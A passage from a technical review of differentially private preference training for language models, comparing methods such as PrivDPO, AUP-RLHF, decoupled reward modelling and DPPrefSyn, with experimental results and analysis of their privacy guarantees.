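The assumption that prompts are public is weakest when annotators write their own, as in PRISM and Chatbot Arena. Those annotators would need full differential privacy, which covers the prompt and answers as well as the label.

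Protecting the text as well as the labels reduces accuracy further, because a label is one bit and a text has many features to hide. Chowdhury and colleagues compare their central result with a similar one for full differential privacy, which protects both. For a model with d weights, the minimum squared error added by privacy grows with d² under full protection and with d when only the labels are protected. With 1,000 weights, the minimum added error, taken as the square root, would therefore be about 32 times larger under full protection.

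### Privacy from the penalty in ordinary training

Training a language model with a reward model already involves some randomness, because the model picks its answers by chance. It also includes a penalty that keeps the model near its starting point. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, so researchers call the method KL-regularised RLHF. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025) prove in *KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* that the randomness and the penalty together can provide label differential privacy without added noise.

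With the penalty, the best possible model gives each answer a probability proportional to

(probability under the starting model) × e^(r/η)

where r is the answer's score and η is the strength of the penalty. A standard tool of differential privacy, the exponential mechanism, chooses its outputs by almost the same formula. If changing one label can move any score by at most 0.01, and η is 0.1, then the probability of any answer changes by a factor of at most e^(2 × 0.01/0.1), or about 1.22. A stronger penalty makes the model less sensitive to the scores and therefore more private.

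Zhang, Shi and colleagues show that one label has less effect on the scores as the dataset grows. For a linear reward with d weights, they get

ε = (2 + 2e^(2B)) × c × d / (nη)

where B limits the size of the weights and c is smaller when the data cover all kinds of answers more evenly. With B = 1, c = 1, 1,000 weights, 100,000 labels and η = 0.1, ε is about 1.7.

This guarantee holds only if the data contain information about each of the d weights. Training must also reach the best possible model, or come so close that the probability of every answer is nearly right. Developers have no practical way to check whether training has done this for a large language model.

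Most importantly, the guarantee covers only a single answer. For ten answers, the simplest calculation multiplies ε by ten, which gives 17 in this example. Zhang, Shi and colleagues acknowledge that this is weaker privacy than methods with added noise provide, since those protect the model itself and allow any number of answers. The guarantee does not protect against an observer who has the model's files and can read the exact probabilities instead of sampling answers. It also applies to each label separately, not to all of an annotator's labels together.

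These limits explain why the result doesn't contradict the leaks from DPO. DPO is designed to reach the same best possible model, with the same kind of penalty, but the observers in the DPO experiments used exact probabilities.

The penalty can also reduce the cost of adding noise. Wu, Thareja and colleagues studied KL-regularised RLHF in the local model, with randomised response. They measured how far the trained model falls short of the best possible one, and proved that this gap shrinks in proportion to

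1 / ((e^ε − 1)² × n)

for ε up to 1, and that no method can do fundamentally better. Four times as many labels reduce the gap to a quarter. Earlier results without the penalty had only halved it. But the two results measure different things, because the newer one counts closeness to the starting model as part of success. It also requires a starting model that already gives good answers reasonably often, since annotators can only compare the answers it writes.

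Wu, Thareja and colleagues also ran a small test with a one-billion-parameter language model on 38,821 preference pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. The last column applies their formula for the value of labels with added noise.

| Training | Win rate on test prompts | Worth of the labels in true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no preference training | 53.8% | None used |
| Randomised response, ε = 0.1 | 53.0% | About 97 |
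| Randomised response, ε = 0.5 | 55.4% | About 2,300 |
| Randomised response, ε = 2 | 60.7% | About 22,500 |
| DPO without privacy | 70.4% | 38,821 |

At ε = 0.1, preference training brought no improvement, which is unsurprising if the labels were worth fewer than 100 true ones. Some of the gap between 60.7% and 70.4% may come from the training method instead of the privacy protection, because the private models used a reward model and PPO, and the test did not include the same method without noise.

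## Tests of private training methods

Wu, Thareja and colleagues could not separate the effect of the noise from the effect of changing the training method. Other researchers have compared private and ordinary training more directly, on language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. Their methods differ in what one privacy budget covers.

| Method | What one budget covers | Where the noise goes |
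|---|---|---|
| PrivDPO | One label | The size of each training step |
| PROPS | One label | The labels, over several stages |
| AUP-RLHF | All the labels from one person | The training of the reward model |
| DP-SGD | One record (prompt, answers and label) | Every parameter in training |
| Decoupled reward modelling | One record | The last layer of the reward model |
| DPPrefSyn | One record | Small reward models that label artificial data |

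The same ε therefore represents a different guarantee in different rows. A method that protects a whole record also protects its label, but not the other 99 labels from the same person.

Private preference training began with smaller models. In 2023, Fan Wu and colleagues published a private version of RLHF with PPO. Zhang and colleagues describe it as using DP-SGD in all three stages: fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning. According to Jiang and colleagues, researchers typically tried such methods on models like RoBERTa and GPT-2, which have millions of parameters rather than billions.

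### Noise in every parameter

DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent) is the standard way to train a neural network with differential privacy. The developer computes a separate gradient for each record and shortens any gradient above a set length, so that no record has too much influence. The developer then averages the gradients and adds random noise to every number in the average.

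Jiang and colleagues used DP-SGD to train Qwen2.5-3B, an open model with three billion parameters, on the Anthropic-HH dataset. They set ε to 16, which allows an observer's odds to change by a factor of up to almost nine million. Even with this weak guarantee, the model ranked only 55% of test pairs correctly, compared with 64% for ordinary DPO and 50% for guessing. Training took six times as long. It also needed over 80 GB of memory on each processor because DP-SGD handles each record's gradient separately.

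Gao and Yang had much more success with DP-SGD on the same dataset. They trained Pythia-2.8B with ε = 2 and asked GPT-4o to compare its answers with the preferred answers in the test data. The model won 37.0% of the time, compared with 38.7% without privacy. Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on preferred answers, which had already raised the win rate from 12.1% to 31.5%. DPO then added 5.5 points with noise and 6.7 without, so the model still learned from the comparisons despite the noise.

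The two teams measured different things, and their training settings may also explain some of the gap. Jiang and colleagues kept the usual settings for DPO, including batches of 64 pairs, and varied only the maximum gradient length. Larger batches would have spread the noise over more records. Their result shows that DP-SGD works badly as a drop-in replacement, but it doesn't rule out that DP-SGD could work with other settings.

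### PrivDPO and noise in one direction

Because a label can move a DPO gradient only along one known line, PrivDPO, Jiang and colleagues' own method, adds noise only there.

Suppose the model gives a 70% chance that the annotator chose answer A. Ordinary DPO takes a step of size 0.3 towards A if the annotator chose A, or 0.7 towards B if the annotator chose B, so the direction of the step reveals the label.

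Let ψ be the size of the ordinary step towards the chosen answer. PrivDPO replaces it with

ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε)

ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), otherwise

where a negative number means a step towards the rejected answer. At ε = 1, the example becomes:

| Annotator's choice | Chance of a step of 0.88 towards A | Chance of a step of 1.28 towards B | Average step |
|---|---|---|---|
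| A | 73% | 27% | 0.3 towards A |
| B | 27% | 73% | 0.7 towards B |

The same two steps are possible whichever answer the annotator chose. The label changes only how likely each step is, by a factor of e¹ (about 2.7), which is what the guarantee allows. The average step is the same as in ordinary DPO, so the noise adds no bias and tends to cancel out over many pairs.

PrivDPO multiplies each pair's loss by a random number before computing the gradient. If the annotator chose A in the example, that number is either 2.94 or −4.27. This has the same effect as changing the pair's gradient directly, which would be impractical because a single gradient for a 32-billion-parameter model takes up more than 100 GB. Multiplying the loss also needs few changes to existing code and adds almost nothing to training time.

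Fine-tuning before DPO usually trains the model only on preferred answers, which would undermine this protection. Jiang and colleagues instead fine-tune on both answers equally, so this stage does not use the labels.

### What PrivDPO cost

The next table shows Jiang and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-3B on Anthropic-HH. The margin is the average difference between the trained model's implicit scores for the preferred and rejected answers.

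| Training | Accuracy at ε = 0.5 | Accuracy at ε = 1 | Margin at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response, then DPO | 58.6% | 60.3% | 0.11 |
| PrivDPO | 59.4% | 63.6% | 0.32 |
| DPO without privacy | 64.8% | 64.8% | 0.39 |

PrivDPO reduced accuracy by 1.2 percentage points at ε = 1 and by 5.4 at ε = 0.5, where it was hardly better than randomised response. On the other two datasets, the same model was less than a point more accurate with PrivDPO than with randomised response at ε = 1. Most of the figures come from a single run, and accuracy varied by about one point between runs.

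The margins differ more because uncorrected flips mainly make a model too unsure, without changing which answer it prefers. In the example, where the model gives A a 70% chance, randomised response at ε = 1 would shrink the average step towards A from 0.3 to 0.03. Training would almost stop there, even if every annotator chose A.

This also makes the comparison unfair to randomised response. Jiang and colleagues trained on the flipped labels without correcting for the flips, although Chowdhury and colleagues had already designed a loss that does so. When applied to DPO, that loss gives a step of 0.41 towards A if the recorded label is A and 0.59 towards B if it is B. Dividing both by 0.46, a constant factor in the loss, gives PrivDPO's two steps, 0.88 and 1.28. The steps match in this way for any ε and any pair. PrivDPO therefore leads because it corrects for the noise, and a developer could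 get the same steps by flipping the labels first and then correcting for the flips.

Flipping labels before training would have two advantages over PrivDPO. PrivDPO needs the true labels during training, whereas a program on the annotator's device could flip labels before the developer sees them. PrivDPO also draws new noise each time it uses a pair, so three passes through the data at ε = 1 per pass use a total privacy budget of 3. Jiang and colleagues made only one pass in their experiments. If the labels are flipped once beforehand, a developer can reuse them without using more of the budget, although further passes would repeat the same wrong labels.

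PrivDPO nearly eliminated the memorisation advantage, which measures how much better an observer guesses training labels than the model's general knowledge would allow:

| Dataset | Ordinary DPO | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 9.76 points | 0.58 | 0.01 |
| TL;DR | 7.36 points | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| UltraFeedback | 9.58 points | 1.02 | 0.85 |

In the earlier 60/40 example, an observer with a 10-point advantage needed about 920 labels from one annotator to infer their group. With a one-point advantage, the observer would need about 92,000. Some of the reduction in advantage may come from the change to fine-tuning rather than the noise, and a more sophisticated attack might recover more information.

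Among larger models trained with ε = 0.5, a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 reached 65.2% accuracy on Anthropic-HH with PrivDPO, compared with 55.5% with uncorrected randomised response. The paper does not report the accuracy of ordinary DPO at this size, so it is unclear how much accuracy the privacy protection loses. The 14-billion-parameter version did about as well, at 65.6%.

The guarantee covers single labels, and Jiang and colleagues leave protecting all of a person's labels to future work. Their method works only with the standard DPO loss, not with variants such as IPO. It also cannot remove what a model learned before private training began, and some of the models they started from may already have been trained on parts of these public datasets.

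PROPS, which Teku and colleagues introduced in 2025, also protects individual labels. It trains in stages, combining randomised labels with labels from the previous stage's model. A model that has learned common preferences could correct some of the labels that randomisation flipped. Jiang and colleagues object that the stages make the method hard to scale, and that it fine-tunes on part of the data without protection.

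### Protecting everything one person contributed

AUP-RLHF, the method of Zhang and colleagues, protects all of a person's labels together, but it too treats the text as public. It averages each person's gradients, so a little noise can hide one person among others with similar tastes. If everyone has the same taste, a person's average over 50 labels varies only about a seventh as much as the gradient from a single label.

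A simpler method, user-wise DP-SGD, also averages each person's gradients. But it sets a fixed maximum length for the average and adds enough noise to hide a contribution of that length, however similar people actually are. Zhang and colleagues compared the noise in the two methods on a summarisation task:

| Privacy budget | Labels per person | Noise in AUP-RLHF | Noise in user-wise DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
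| ε = 8 | 50 | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| ε = 3 | 10 | 0.18 | 0.81 |
| ε = 3 | 50 | 0.46 | 1.18 |
| ε = 1 | 50 | 2.43 | 2.40 |

When the total number of labels is fixed, more labels per person means fewer people, so more noise is needed to hide each person's contribution. At ε = 1 and 50 labels per person, AUP-RLHF no longer had an advantage.

The main summarisation test used 1,800 people with 50 labels each. GPT-4 compared summaries from the trained model with summaries from the same model before preference training. With Gemma-2-2B (about two billion parameters), AUP-RLHF won 63% of comparisons at ε = 8 but 39% at ε = 3. No method reached 50% at ε = 3, so private training made the model worse than no preference training.

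The successful result had a weak privacy guarantee. With a privacy budget of 8, a person's labels could raise an observer's estimate of the chance that the person belongs to a group from 5% to over 99%. With a budget of 1, the estimate could rise to at most 12.5%.

Real projects may also be harder to protect than this test suggests. Zhang and colleagues chose the number of people and the number of labels per person. If they created these "people" by grouping labels at random, the averages would be more alike than those of real annotators, whose tastes differ, and the method depends on that similarity. A team the size of InstructGPT's, with 40 contractors, would also be harder to protect than 1,800 people because each person's labels would be combined with those of far fewer others.

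### Noise only in the reward model

*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* protects the whole record, including the text, but uses DP-SGD only to train the reward model. An existing language model writes several answers to each new prompt, and the method returns the one with the highest reward model score. Choosing among answers does not use the private data again, so it causes no further privacy loss. The developer could also publish the reward model under the same guarantee.

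The researchers train only the reward model's last layer, so DP-SGD adds noise to few parameters. Training only the last layer also limits the length of each gradient, so DP-SGD rarely has to shorten one and distort the training.

They trained on 32,000 Anthropic-HH pairs and tested on 8,000 others, using Gemma-2B:

| Method | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO with DP-SGD | 51.9% | 51.9% | 52.0% |
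| Reward model and PPO-style training, both with DP-SGD | 53.0% | 52.9% | 52.8% |
| DP-SGD in the reward model only | 58.9% | 59.4% | 59.7% |

These percentages are not directly comparable. For the last row, the researchers checked whether the reward model gave the preferred answer a higher score, while for the other two they checked whether the language model gave it a higher total probability. Each additional word lowers an answer's total probability, so even a well-trained language model could do badly on this test when the preferred answer is longer. Without results for non-private training, there is no way to tell how much of the shortfall in any row comes from the noise.

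Accuracy in the last row barely changes with ε, which suggests that noise is not the main limit. The researchers think the main limit is the frozen layers. A larger privacy budget reduces the noise, but the last layer can still use only the information that the layers below it provide.

This method moves some of the computation from training to use, because each extra answer the language model writes for the reward model to choose from takes computing time. In one example, a user asked for a company founder's phone number. The reward model picked an invented number when the language model wrote two or four answers, and a refusal when it wrote eight or more. One example can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a reward model can choose a good answer only if the language model writes one.

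### DPPrefSyn and the source of its advantage

Gao and Yang's method, DPPrefSyn, also protects whole records by replacing them with artificial ones. It takes the arrows described earlier, one for each real pair, reduces each to 20 numbers and sorts them into five clusters. It then trains a small reward model for each cluster. It adds noise in all three steps.

To make the artificial data, a language model writes five answers to a public prompt. The program picks a cluster at random, favoring larger clusters, and scores the answers with that cluster's reward model. It then labels the highest-scoring answer as preferred and the lowest-scoring as rejected. The artificial data never includes the private prompts and answers, and anyone can train any number of models on it without using more of the privacy budget.

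Models trained on this data did better than models trained on the real data, even without privacy protection. The table gives win rates for Pythia-2.8B, first after fine-tuning on preferred answers and then after DPO.

| Training data | Anthropic-HH, fine-tuned | Anthropic-HH, after DPO | TL;DR, fine-tuned | TL;DR, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, no privacy | 31.98% | 38.72% | 23.82% | 64.52% |
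| Real, DP-SGD at ε = 2 | 31.53% | 37.02% | 22.57% | 62.02% |
| Artificial, ε = 2 | 55.21% | 56.48% | 62.49% | 68.54% |

Noise is unlikely to improve a model, so the artificial data must have some other advantage. On Anthropic-HH, the artificial data had nearly all of its lead before DPO, when the models had trained only on preferred answers. Gao and Yang attribute the gain at this stage mainly to the language model that wrote those answers. On TL;DR, the artificial data led by 40 points after fine-tuning but by only 6.5 after DPO, because training on real comparisons closed most of the gap.

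A test with two different answer-writing models supports this explanation. It used another dataset, OpenAssistant, with ε = 4:

| Model in training | Real data with DP-SGD | Artificial data, answers by Qwen-3-4B | Artificial data, answers by Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 54.9% | 86.5% | 51.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 30.1% | 36.2% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 45.8% | 60.3% | 42.3% |

The private data were the same in every column. When Llama-3-8B wrote the answers, the artificial data did worse than the real data for two of the three models. Better candidate answers therefore seem to explain much of DPPrefSyn's advantage.

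DPPrefSyn's prompts and answer-writing model may not explain all of its advantage over other methods. Its private reward models chose which of the five answers became the preferred one, so annotators' tastes also influenced the fine-tuning. Gao and Yang report that DPPrefSyn still did better when every method used the same prompts or the same answer-writing model. Comparing it with a version that picks the preferred answer at random from the same five would show how much the private labels add.

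On Anthropic-HH, the noise lowered the win rate after DPO only slightly, from 57.5% with no noise to 55.1% at ε = 0.5, probably because each small reward model has only 20 weights to learn. But DPPrefSyn discards clusters that are too small to train on privately. With five clusters, the cut-off is a ninth of the data, so a taste that appears in 5% of pairs could disappear from the artificial data unless it shares a cluster with a more common one.

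Gao and Yang also ran Feng and colleagues' membership test, again on OpenAssistant. The table gives the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing.

| Model in training | Real data, no privacy | Real data, DP-SGD at ε = 4 | Artificial data, no noise | Artificial data, ε = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

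(The artificial data in this table used answers by Qwen-3-4B.) DP-SGD reduced the leak only slightly. Its guarantee permits this, since ε = 4 allows the odds to change by a factor of about 55. The attack failed on the final models trained on artificial data, even without noise, because they had never trained on the private text. The test therefore doesn't show whether the noise in DPPrefSyn works. An attack on the small reward models, which do learn from the private records, would be more informative.

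### From single records to people, and from tests to use

All of these attacks target single records. Jiang and colleagues tried to guess one label, and Gao and Yang tried to detect whether one pair was in the training data. Neither group tried to infer an annotator's name, religion or country from that person's combined labels, so the results do not measure how much the methods reduce re-identification or attribute inference. Zhang and colleagues compared the trained models' quality and the amount of noise, and relied on the mathematical guarantee for privacy.

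In the experiments that protect single labels or records, each record consists of a prompt, two answers and a label, with no code for the annotator. This would have made it difficult to test whether protection makes annotators' attributes harder to infer. PRISM and Community Alignment link labels to people, so researchers could use them to compare attribute inference before and after protection.

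Three of PrivDPO's authors work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen language models, and Jiang did the work as an intern there. The team published its code and describes the method as a practical step towards deployment. But the experiments used public datasets, and the paper does not describe Alibaba using PrivDPO in a product.

Google used differential privacy to train VaultGemma, a language model with about one billion parameters that it released in 2025. Jiang and colleagues cite this model, but its privacy protection applies to pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of ordinary text and no preference labels are involved.

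Companies that train models through another firm's service may have fewer options. OpenAI, for example, lets customers fine-tune its GPT-4.1 models with DPO. A customer who can upload preference pairs but cannot change the loss could still flip some labels at random before uploading. This would protect the annotators from OpenAI as well as from users of the finished model, but without a correction for the flips, the model would learn weaker preferences.
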